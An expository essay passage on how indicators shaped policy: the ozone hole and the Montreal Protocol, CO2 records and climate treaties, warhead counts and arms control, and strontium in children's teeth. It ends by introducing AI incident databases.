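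His version is partly true. Scientists expected CFCs to reduce the world's ozone by only about 1% a decade, and mainly higher in the atmosphere. When the data showed a far larger loss where they hadn't expected it, it was natural to suspect a faulty instrument first. A record of the damage existed for a year and a half before anyone published it. The processing backlog accounted for about eight months of that delay, the wrong reading from the South Pole for about four, and the wait for a conference for most of the rest.

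### What the negotiators made of it

The NASA team showed the first map of the hole at a conference in Prague in August 1985. Rowland borrowed a copy at another meeting that month and passed it to *The New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November. By the time formal negotiations opened in December 1986, newspaper readers had been seeing pictures of the hole for a year.

Benedick nevertheless says that the hole did not count as evidence in the talks. Most scientists regarded it as an anomaly. The models of ozone depletion had not predicted it, and it might have had a natural cause. (Shanklin's letter had asked whether a volcanic eruption in Mexico was responsible.) Elsewhere, thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the few available measurements of UV-B at the ground showed it decreasing. The American delegation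 had a policy of never overstating the science, so that opponents would have nothing to attack. Building its case on a hole that nobody could explain would therefore have been a large risk.

The negotiators did use models. Haas lists a document from a scientific meeting that UNEP held in 1987 to compare how different limits on CFCs would affect the ozone layer. The comparison used computer simulations of global ozone, the same kind of model that had failed to predict the hole.

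This is why Benedick calls the treaty preventive. He has an interest in saying so, because it credits the negotiators with foresight and because in 2005 he was urging senators to draw a lesson from the treaty for climate change. But he was already making the claim in January 1988, when he published an article on the treaty in *The Washington Post* with the subtitle "Acting Before the Disaster". Bhartia and McPeters, who helped to map the hole and so had reason to play up its importance, also write that it arguably had no direct influence on the signing.

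The terms of the treaty fit this account too. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. CFCs last so long that halving emissions would not have stopped them from building up. Suppose a chemical lasts 100 years on average and the air holds 20 years' worth of emissions. About 1% of the stock breaks down each year, which equals 20% of a year's emissions. Halving emissions would still add two and a half times as much as breaks down, so the concentration would keep rising. A government that believed CFCs had already opened a hole in the ozone layer would hardly have thought a 50% cut was enough.

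But the terms were also a compromise, so they are better evidence of what the least willing governments would accept than of what the Americans believed. The European Community, then twelve countries, was the main opponent of controls. It followed its chemical companies' position so closely that the Americans once came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

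### Attention without proof

Grundmann gives the hole a bigger role. Before 1986, he writes, people described ozone depletion as a slow thinning, like cloth wearing out. The word "hole" made the problem seem urgent, and the surprise of the discovery focused policymakers' attention. He contrasts this with climate change, which has many symbols, from chimneys to polar bears, none of them surprising.

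This contradicts Benedick less directly than it may seem to. Scientists can leave a finding out of their case because they cannot explain it, while the same finding gets a minister to pay attention to the issue. On 6 September 1987, ten days before the signing, the British newspaper *The Observer* ran a story headlined "Cancer-Causing Hole in the Sky Is Man-Made", without waiting for scientists to explain the hole.

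Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, explains why the ozone threat caught the public's interest. He assumes that most people know little science and have little reason to learn more. He argues that the ozone threat overcame this because people could understand it through simple metaphors from popular culture, and because it created a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate, concrete risk to everyday life. A shield with a hole that lets radiation through is easy to picture. Climate change offered neither simple metaphors nor the sense of a hot crisis.

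People certainly remembered the ozone hole. *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann 2002) quotes a 1995 observation by Kempton and colleagues that Americans were coming to understand the greenhouse effect as a kind of ozone hole. Most people in Ranney and Clark's survey also wrongly blamed warming on ozone depletion. But Ungar's argument is about public understanding, and what the public understood in the 1990s is weak evidence about a negotiation in 1987.

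Public understanding probably did matter in one episode late in the talks. Opponents of the treaty within the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position, and suggested among other things that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed the idea, and Reagan personally confirmed his support for strong controls. The ridicule worked because people already knew that less ozone meant more ultraviolet light. Nobody has measured how much of that knowledge came from the ozone hole and how much from the spray-can debate ten years earlier.

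The American delegation also worked to keep the subject in the news. Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat who took part in the negotiations, recalled that the Americans kept in constant contact with the media to raise public expectations and so pressure reluctant governments. American embassies lobbied abroad, American scientists travelled to make the case for controls, and American environmental groups campaigned in Europe and Japan. The groups were effective enough in Britain that its government asked the State Department in April 1987 to restrain them.

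Grundmann counted eight articles on the subject in *The New York Times* in the weeks before the signing, and only two in the whole German press. The counts are small, and they do not show whether the coverage influenced governments or the reverse. American newspapers may have covered the treaty more because their government was leading the talks. Lang left open whether the pressure had changed the Europeans' position or they had simply reconsidered.

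### Spray cans, few producers and equal rules

Some explanations of the treaty rely very little on the ozone hole. Five companies in four countries (DuPont and Allied Chemical in the United States, Hoechst in Germany, ICI in Britain and Atochem in France) dominated world CFC production, and the industry was a small part of the world economy. Developing countries produced very few CFCs and, according to Grundmann, played no role in the negotiations. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone depletion was a rich man's problem and needed a rich man's solution. Agreement is much easier to reach when so few parties have to change what they do.

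These facts help explain why a treaty was possible but not why it came in 1987, since the industry had been just as concentrated in 1977.

Grundmann says that substitutes for CFCs were cheap, and this must have helped with spray cans. For refrigerators, foams and cleaning electronics, it is less clear whether the cheap substitutes came before the treaty or after it. Benedick says that the 1987 targets were beyond the best technology then available, and that companies developed substitutes because the treaty guaranteed that the market for CFCs would shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes. AT&T later replaced one CFC, used for cleaning circuit boards, with a product made from citrus fruit. If Benedick is right, low costs were partly a result of the treaty, and nobody could have counted on them beforehand.

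American companies also had a commercial reason to want a treaty. They complained that the spray-can ban was unfair because it applied to them and not to their European competitors, and international limits would put both under the same rules. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, announced that it would accept such limits. European producers kept resisting and citing scientific uncertainty. Both groups had seen the same pictures of Antarctica, so the pictures alone cannot explain why only the Americans changed their minds.

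But unequal rules cannot explain when the American companies changed their position, because the companies had already operated under those rules for eight years. Something must have changed in 1985 or 1986, and the ozone hole is one candidate.

Another is the 1986 scientific assessment. In the early 1980s, bodies including NASA, the European Community and the British government produced six separate reports on the state of ozone science. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist, told Grundmann that industry had used the differences between them. Watson persuaded researchers to write a single report instead, and about 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year. Benedick attributes American industry's change of position to this growing scientific consensus.

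Haas makes a broader version of the same argument. He describes the scientists and sympathetic officials as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and want the same policies. By winning over the American government and DuPont, the largest producer, this network changed the situation every other government and company faced. Haas bases his account on more than 35 interviews from 1988 to 1990, when memories were fresh, but people who took part in a success may overrate their own arguments. Grundmann doubts that the assessments drove events. He thinks governments used them mainly to justify controls, and that rising public concern, which activist scientists helped create, mattered much more.

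The report on the hole, the joint assessment and the industry's change of position all came within 16 months, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered most. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that the hole made it easier to get attention for a treaty that some governments already wanted and that covered an industry unusually easy to regulate. Nothing suggests that any government changed its position because of the hole alone.

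### From a mystery to a target

While diplomats were finishing the text in Montreal, scientists were flying through the hole in a converted spy plane and a DC-8. Their first results, announced about two weeks after the signing, showed a lot of active chlorine in the air over Antarctica and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In October Michael McElroy, a chemist at Harvard, told a Senate hearing that there was no longer any reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely to blame, and called for immediate further cuts.

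In March 1988 NASA and NOAA released the report of the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had re-examined all the earlier measurements. The panel found that ozone had declined by a small but statistically significant amount between 1969 and 1986 over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, including North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.

Accounts differ on how far the panel settled the cause. Benedick says that its report implicated CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, "beyond dispute". Grundmann, citing the political scientist Karen Litfin, says that the panel agreed that ozone was declining around the world but not on why. The accounts may differ partly because the evidence was much better for Antarctica, where aircraft had measured the chlorine directly, than for the slight decline in the north. Later research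 supports Benedick about the hole. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) describes man-made chemicals as the hole's primary cause.

Governments then moved quickly. In September 1988 the head of the EPA called for a total ban on the chemicals. The twelve countries of the European Community agreed to a total ban in March 1989, and 93 countries did the same in London in June 1990.

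At this stage the hole directly affected how strict the rules became. If CFCs caused it, then holding chlorine at its current level would make the hole permanent. According to Benedick, chlorine would have to fall from 3 parts per billion to 2, roughly the level of the early 1970s, for the hole to close. (A sharp threshold at that level is doubtful, but negotiators did not know this.) A 50% cut could not achieve that, so governments had to end production almost completely. The hole gave negotiators a target level for chlorine, which they had not had from the models' range of disputed forecasts.

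Bhartia and McPeters have no doubt that the ozone hole helped the public and policymakers accept the phase-out. It is hard to say how much it helped, because the Trends Panel also reported ozone loss over the negotiating countries, where their own voters lived. That finding might have been enough to win acceptance without the hole.

Later amendments expanded the treaty from 8 chemicals to over 90 by 2005. Governments added the solvent carbon tetrachloride in 1990. In 1992 they added the pesticide methyl bromide and the HCFCs that industry had adopted as a less damaging replacement for CFCs.

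### A limit on chemicals

Neither the hole nor skin cancer appears in any of the treaty's limits. They apply to the production and consumption of listed chemicals, both of which are drivers. The State Department proposed a formula for consumption before the second round of talks in February 1987, and the treaty adopted essentially the same one:

consumption = production + imports − exports − amounts destroyed

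This assigns each tonne to the country that uses it, so a country without a factory still has a limit to meet.

A tonne of one chemical can do much more damage than a tonne of another, so the treaty gives each an ozone-depleting potential. This is the amount of ozone a tonne of the chemical would destroy, divided by the amount a tonne of CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, would destroy. The values in the 1987 text were 1 for CFC-11 and CFC-12, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 10 for halon 1301. A country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's value, then adds up the results separately for CFCs and halons.

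Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and exports 300 of them, makes 500 tonnes of CFC-113 for its own use, and imports 100 tonnes of CFC-12. Its weighted consumption is (700 × 1) + (500 × 0.8) + (100 × 1), or 1,200 tonnes. It can use any mix of cuts to halve that to 600 tonnes.

The ozone-depleting potential includes an estimate of damage in a limit on causes. Governments could agree on it while they still disagreed about how much ozone the world would lose, because it is a ratio of one chemical's estimated damage to another's. If a model overstates the damage from every chemical by the same proportion, the error cancels out in the ratio.

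A limit on the size of the hole would not have worked. No one can say how much of the hole Italy or Japan caused, and it responds to chemicals that countries released decades ago. It also changes with the weather. The 2025 hole was small. According to WMO, its ozone deficit, the mass of ozone missing from it, peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. Under a legal limit on the hole's area, every country might have complied one year and broken the law the next without changing what it did.

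Limits on causes have a weakness too, because they cover only the activities that negotiators thought to include. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Governments assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions of this kind are slowing the recovery. Countries' reports can also be wrong. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, governments at their November 2026 meeting discussed a persistent gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the larger emissions that scientists infer from measurements of the air. HFC-23 is a greenhouse gas that the treaty now also covers.

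### The hole in 2026

By that meeting, the head of the Ozone Secretariat could say that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but the hole was still there. NOAA reported that it covered an average of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October 2026, more than twice the area of the United States. It peaked on 18 September at 27.1 million square kilometres, about 90% of the record set in September 2000. Ozone over the South Pole fell to its lowest level of the year, 105 Dobson units, on 17 October.

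The Ozone Secretariat acknowledged in a news item that readers might find this confusing and spent a paragraph explaining the effect of the polar winds, although the image once needed almost no explanation.

According to WMO, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports newer research suggesting that feedstock emissions and spacecraft debris could delay the recovery by up to ten years, into the 2070s. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

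## How carbon dioxide levels and bomb stockpiles are used in politics and law

The ozone treaty limited the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, while the public followed images of the ozone hole. The best-known numbers for climate change and nuclear war are the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and the number of warheads in the world's arsenals. Both measure a cause of harm rather than the harm itself, but governments have built treaties around them.

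### The record from Mauna Loa

Charles David Keeling, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano, in March 1958. His first reading was 313 parts per million (ppm), according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). He soon found that the concentration peaks each May, falls while northern plants are growing and rises again in autumn. He also found that the level rose every year.

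The observatory stands about 3,400 metres above sea level, far from factories and cities. NOAA's *Trends in CO2* explains that each monthly figure is an average that leaves out hours when local sources could affect the air. NOAA has run its own instruments beside those of Scripps since 1974, so each record can be checked against the other. For May 2026, Scripps reported 432.0 ppm and NOAA 432.3, a difference of less than 0.1%. When an eruption buried the access road in lava in November 2022, scientists continued the record from a neighbouring volcano until they could reach the observatory by helicopter and restart the instruments.

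EcoPortal's *La NOAA registra un récord en el ritmo de crecimiento del CO₂* (2026) gives a monthly average carbon dioxide level of 426.69 ppm for October 2026, more than a third above Keeling's first reading. ECOticias' *CO₂ en el aire hoy, 21 de noviembre* (2026) gives a daily average of 429.2 ppm for 19 November. Both figures are below the May peak only because of the season.

The carbon dioxide record is precise, but it is a poor measure of what people emitted in a particular year. According to NOAA figures reported by EcoPortal, the level rose by 1.84 ppm in 2022 and 3.33 ppm in 2024. The second rise was about 80% larger, although fossil fuel emissions grew by only a few per cent over those years. Most of the difference arose because forests and other vegetation absorb less carbon dioxide in hot, dry years. The Met Office's *Strong El Niño drives 2027 CO₂ rise towards record levels* (2026)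 forecasts that a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, will have the same effect again. Quarnstrom (2026), in *Forecasts Say Super El Niño Will Accelerate Climate Change*, quotes the British forecasters as calling the predicted rise the largest annual rise they have ever forecast.

The effects of weather on carbon dioxide levels mostly cancel out over decades. According to a NOAA report reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026), the concentration has risen in proportion to fossil fuel emissions since about 1850, and about half of the carbon dioxide from those fuels has stayed in the air.

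### Four hundred parts per million

Carbon dioxide levels rise every year, which rarely makes news. In January 2013, scientists at Scripps could see that the daily reading would soon pass 400 ppm, and they decided to publicize the milestone. Rosen (2013), in *Scripps launches Twitter carbon dioxide-meter*, reports that Robert Monroe, a Scripps communications officer, began posting the daily figure on Twitter on 7 March, when it was 398.57 ppm, partly to build suspense. On 9 May, the Scripps instrument averaged 400.08 ppm and NOAA's averaged 400.03 ppm.

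A carbon dioxide level of 400 ppm has no special effect on the climate. Pieter Tans, who led NOAA's measurements, told Discover that it was not very different from 390 or 410. Ralph Keeling, who had taken over his father's carbon dioxide record, called it a "psychological threshold", according to KCUR's *'Dangerous Territory'* (2013). Both scientists issued press releases the day after the level reached 400 ppm because a big, round number was a chance to remind people how fast carbon dioxide was rising.

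Commentators disagreed about how much attention the 400 ppm announcement got. Yulsman, in *Carbon Dioxide Hits 400 ppm*, describes a "storm of media coverage". Andrew Simms, of the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, complained in *The Ecologist* that the news had "caused barely a ripple". He checked the front pages of nine British national newspapers the next day, and only *The Independent* led with the story. *The Guardian* covered it inside but led with horsemeat in the food supply.

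Both descriptions can be accurate, because many outlets ran the story but few gave it much prominence. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *experts co2 record illustrates scary trend* (2013) lists reports by the Associated Press, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *The Wall Street Journal* and NPR. But the evening news programmes of the three big American networks carried only 30 climate stories in 2013, up from 29 in 2012, according to Climate Central. Some of the coverage was also thin. A critic at Knight Science Journalism read the early reports in April and found that most reworked the Scripps press release.

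By mid-May the project's website had more than 100,000 views, up from what Monroe guessed was "maybe 20" before the campaign caught on in late April. Any effect of the publicity on public opinion is harder to find. In April 2013, 63% of Americans thought that global warming was happening and 16% thought it was not, according to George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2013). When the university repeated the survey in November, 63% still thought it was happening and 23% thought it was not.

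These surveys cannot isolate the effect of one news story. In the seven months between them, President Obama gave a major speech on climate policy and the United Nations' climate science body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), published a new assessment. The milestone might have prevented a larger rise in disbelief, but the surveys should have detected a large, lasting gain in belief, and they found none. Google search records from 2004 to 2013 fit this result. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) reports that heavy coverage of climate events produced only short bursts of interest.

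### Tonnes, concentrations and degrees

A legal limit has to specify what each party must do, but, as the OECD pointed out, nobody can attribute the concentration of carbon dioxide to one country. One part per million corresponds to about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose a country that emits 400 million tonnes a year cuts its emissions by a tenth. If half of that carbon dioxide would have stayed in the air, the cut slows the yearly rise by about 0.0026 ppm. NOAA's uncertainty for the global average is 0.05 ppm, about 20 times as much, so even the best instruments would not detect the cut.

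Officials can calculate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels without measuring the air. Burning 12 tonnes of carbon produces 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a tonne of coal that is 70% carbon produces about 2.6 tonnes. Governments already know roughly how much fuel their economies burn, because they tax it and keep trade records. A treaty can therefore assign each state an amount in tonnes, which officials can check against those records. Emissions from cleared forests are harder to estimate. Over the long run, scientists can check the world's combined accounts against the Mauna Loa record of carbon dioxide in the air.

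The first climate treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, set its goal as a concentration. Article 2 of the convention, which governments adopted in 1992, calls for greenhouse gases to stabilise at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but it gives no figure for that level. Holding emissions steady would not achieve this goal, because carbon dioxide would keep building up in the atmosphere.

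Grundmann notes that there is still no agreement on a safe concentration. One reason is that scientists don't know exactly how much warming a given concentration causes. A common approximation is

warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

Here C is the concentration in ppm, 280 is roughly the level before industry, and S is the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. To find the concentration that would eventually bring 2 °C of warming, the formula can be rearranged:

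C = 280 × 2^(2/S)

Grundmann cites the IPCC's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C for S, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. With that range, the concentration that would limit warming to 2 °C is between about 380 and 710 ppm. The world has already passed the lower figure, while the upper one would allow many more decades of emissions. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range for S to 2.5 to 4 °C, which still gives about 400 to 490 ppm. The calculation leaves out other greenhouse gases and the cooling effect of some air pollution. Even if S were known exactly, governments would have to agree on how much warming is dangerous, which depends partly on their values.

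The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 returned to limiting emissions. It required rich countries to cut theirs by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Like the ozone treaty, it used a weighted total, in this case tonnes of "carbon dioxide equivalent". The limits were clear but covered only some of the world's emissions, because the United States never ratified the treaty and developing countries, including China, had no limits.

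In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set a temperature goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C and trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. Each country chooses its own contribution and reports on it, but the agreement does not require these contributions to add up to the goal.

Temperature is more directly linked to the damage than concentration is, and negotiators could set a temperature goal without agreeing on a value for S. But estimating how much more the world can emit brings the uncertainty back. The IPCC estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. A further tenth of a degree therefore corresponds to between 160 and 370 billion tonnes, or roughly four to nine years of emissions at the present rate. Governments have never agreed how to divide such a budget.

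Like the ozone hole, temperature varies with the weather. Late in November 2026, *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week* (Baddour, 2026) reported the first full week above 2 °C. *'A planetary pressure cooker'* (BusinessGreen, 2026) then reported that November was the first full month above that level. Scientists usually judge the Paris goals by averages over about 20 years, so neither record means the world has missed the 2 °C goal. Even if it had, no particular country would have broken a limit.

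Stanners and colleagues expected attention to move from environmental states and impacts towards drivers once governments had accepted a problem. International climate goals moved in that direction only for a time, going from greenhouse gas concentrations to emissions and then to temperature. National laws fit the expectation better. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, for example, sets binding five-year limits on the country's emissions.

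### Counting warheads from outside

Carbon dioxide is in the air for anyone to measure, whereas governments hide their warheads. Researchers therefore count what they can see, such as missile silos, submarines and bomber bases in satellite images, and combine it with budgets, official statements and past treaty declarations. They then estimate how many warheads each missile or aircraft carries and how many more are in storage:

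stockpile = (launchers in use × warheads per launcher) + warheads in storage

At the start of 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, an American research group, estimated that nine countries had a total of about 12,200 nuclear warheads. About 9,600 of these were in military stockpiles, and the rest were waiting to be dismantled. Russia's stockpile had about 4,300 warheads, America's about 3,700 and China's about 600.

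The federation's figure for the United States is easy to check. In July 2024 the US government announced that it had 3,748 warheads the previous September. The federation's estimate was 3,708, about 1% too low. An accurate estimate wasn't hard to make, because the government had published a total of 3,750 three years earlier.

China publishes nothing comparable. In 2021, researchers looking at commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos under construction in its northern deserts. The silos would hold 900 warheads if each eventually held a missile with three, but only 100 if China filled a third of them with one warhead each. The images clearly show the silos but leave a ninefold range for the number of warheads, which matters more.

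### The missile gap

A wide range of estimates lets people choose the figure that suits their argument. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American intelligence estimates over the next year allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

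John F. Kennedy, then a senator, made the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of secret photographs from spy planes, but he would not reveal them. The first successful spy satellite returned its pictures in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and historians now think the true number was about four. The United States had several times as many and had been ahead throughout.

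Both sides in the American argument treated missile counts as a measure of strength. Kennedy's supporters took a rising Soviet count as evidence that their own country had too few missiles, rather than that the world had too many. As president, Kennedy built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. The false estimate of Soviet missiles helped to justify the larger arsenal, though it could have served as a warning about nuclear war. It was not the only reason for the buildup, since the Air Force had asked for far more missiles than it got.

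Khrushchev's boast also shows that a government with few missiles may want its rivals to believe it has many, whereas a government accused of emitting too much carbon dioxide has a reason to underreport its emissions.

### Ceilings and inspectors

The same counts later made arms control possible. In 1972 the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which each could count from space. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads per missile, so both countries fitted missiles with several warheads and their warhead totals kept rising. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules.

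New START, which took effect in February 2011, lowered the ceiling to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, those ready for use on long-range weapons. It also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. At a missile base, inspectors could pick a missile and count the objects on its tip. The hosts could cover these objects to hide their design.

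New START's warhead total depended partly on its counting rules. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, even though a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, and it left out short-range weapons and everything in storage. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, when its full stockpile was more than 4,000. Governments could verify the declared number because they had defined it around things inspectors could see.

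The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen by more than 80% since 1986, when there were about 70,000. Treaties account for only part of this fall. The Cold War was ending when the steepest cuts began, and in 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without any treaty. Treaty limits and inspections helped each side trust that the other was making its cuts, but the decline in hostility probably did more to make the cuts acceptable.

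Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but said it would keep to its limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the two countries had no agreed limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades, apart from a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

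Those six months passed without an agreement. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, that Washington wanted a better deal that included China, and that the two sides were not talking. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman complained at the end of September that negotiations had still not begun.

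Signs were more encouraging in November, though the reports come from Russian state media. RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026) reported that the American ambassador to NATO thought a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) reported that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents had agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Neither report mentions a numerical limit.

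### Strontium in children's teeth

Nuclear weapons once had an indicator close to harm. Explosions in the open air scatter radioactive material, called fallout, around the world. It contains strontium-90, which takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. Strontium-90 resembles calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and settles in growing bones and teeth.

In December 1958, a group of scientists and residents in St Louis, Missouri, began asking parents for their children's milk teeth. The physician Louise Reiss ran the survey in its first years, and it eventually collected about 320,000 teeth. Milk teeth form around the time of birth and keep their strontium, so researchers could tell from a tooth how much strontium the child had absorbed in the womb and in infancy.

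The amount of strontium in children's teeth was a harm-showing indicator, like the ozone hole, because parents saw the contamination itself as damage and did not need a chain of reasoning to object to it. For the strontium to make someone ill, its radiation had to damage cells and that damage had to lead to cancer, which it rarely would at such doses. Scientists at the time disagreed about how many people would become ill, if any.

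In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. People often credit the tooth survey with helping to bring it about, and there is some evidence for this. Reiss's husband, also a physician, presented the survey to the Senate when it was considering the treaty. In a television address that July, Kennedy had argued for the ban partly by mentioning children with cancer in their bones.

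The dates suggest, however, that the survey played only a small part in bringing about a test ban. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that September. India's prime minister called for a halt to testing within weeks of the explosion. Negotiations on a ban opened in Geneva in October 1958, before the survey had collected any teeth. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests only in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister proposed one again in September 1961. Reiss published the survey's first results in *Science* that November.

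Those results covered children born in the early and middle 1950s, because children start to lose their milk teeth at about six. Among these children, those born later had more strontium-90 in their teeth. The survey's most quoted finding, that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much as children born in 1950, could not have influenced the treaty, because the children born in 1963 did not lose their teeth until about 1969. Measurements of strontium in milk, which the government was already publishing, gave warning much sooner. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement.

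At most, the teeth added to an existing fear of fallout and made the treaty easier to defend in the Senate, but nobody has measured how much they added.

The treaty reduced fallout. The three countries that signed it stopped testing in the atmosphere, and strontium-90 in milk fell, though France and China continued atmospheric tests for years. But the treaty did not curb the arms race. The United States exploded more bombs after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. Its stockpile grew from about 28,000 warheads in 1963 to a peak of about 31,000 in 1967, while the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 to about 40,000 by 1986.

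The United States and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty mainly because they could not agree on how many inspections it would take to tell a small explosion from an earthquake, and neither was ready to give up its weapons. They could agree only to ban the tests that spread fallout, so the treaty's limits are not evidence that the tooth survey diverted them from disarmament. But the historian Paul Boyer found that American activism against nuclear weapons faded soon after the treaty, and he gave the end of visible fallout as one of several reasons.

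Policy based on a harm-showing number seems to target whatever causes the harm shown. For the ozone layer, that cause was also the main danger, because the CFCs that had opened the hole would have enlarged it. Fallout from tests was a side effect of nuclear weapons, and governments could eliminate it while the risk of nuclear war remained. A count of warheads had its faults, but it measured the weapons that such a war would use.

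### When the driver is also a benefit

Unlike death counts and maps of the ozone hole, indicators of causes, such as carbon dioxide emissions and warhead counts, often also measure something that the people responsible for those causes want. A country's emissions reflect its heating, transport and industry, and its government may see its warheads as protection from attack. The people who would have to reduce emissions or warheads may therefore welcome an increase.

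This was a smaller problem for CFCs. People wanted cold refrigerators, not the chemicals inside them, and the industry could replace those. Grundmann points out that carbon dioxide has a central place in the economy and that governments could not simply ban it as they banned CFCs. Economists often split emissions into four factors to show how closely the gas is tied to what people want:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × CO₂ per unit of energy

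Few governments would try to reduce population or income per person. If population grows by 1% a year and income per person by 2%, the other two factors together have to fall by about 3% a year to keep emissions level. To halve emissions in ten years, those two factors would have to fall by more than 9% a year. A drop in emissions does not by itself show progress on these factors. Emissions fell by about 5% in 2020 because lockdowns stopped people from working and travelling, and no government wanted to repeat that.

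When a country can replace coal with wind or solar power at a similar cost, its emissions become a worse measure of its prosperity, and a limit on them becomes easier to accept.

Warheads have no such substitute, but much of their value depends on how many a rival has. A government that wants to match its rival can accept a lower number if the rival does too, so an equal ceiling can leave both feeling as safe as before. That reasoning suited two countries with arsenals of similar size. It is harder to apply to three when China has about 600 warheads and Russia and the United States each have several thousand. An equal ceiling at the present Russian or American level would allow China to build thousands more, while limiting each country to its present level would keep China permanently behind. China has said that Russia and the United States should reduce their arsenals first.

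## What counts of AI incidents and injuries can show

Most well-known AI indicators show causes, as carbon dioxide levels and warhead counts do. They measure what AI systems can do, how many people use them or how much computing power companies devote to them. The closest AI equivalent of a death count is a tally of AI incidents, events in which an AI system is implicated in harm. The public tallies come mostly from news reports, so they depend on publicity as well as harm.

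### Two collections and a classifier

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Its founder, McGregor (2026), recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began work on it in late 2018 because AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes, whereas aviation had become safe by studying its accidents. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors decide whether AI played a large enough part, then group all reports of the same event into one numbered entry. The database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event", so it includes near misses and unproven accusations.

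The other large collection is automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a pipeline in which a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which have caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly cause harm) and unrelated news. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry.

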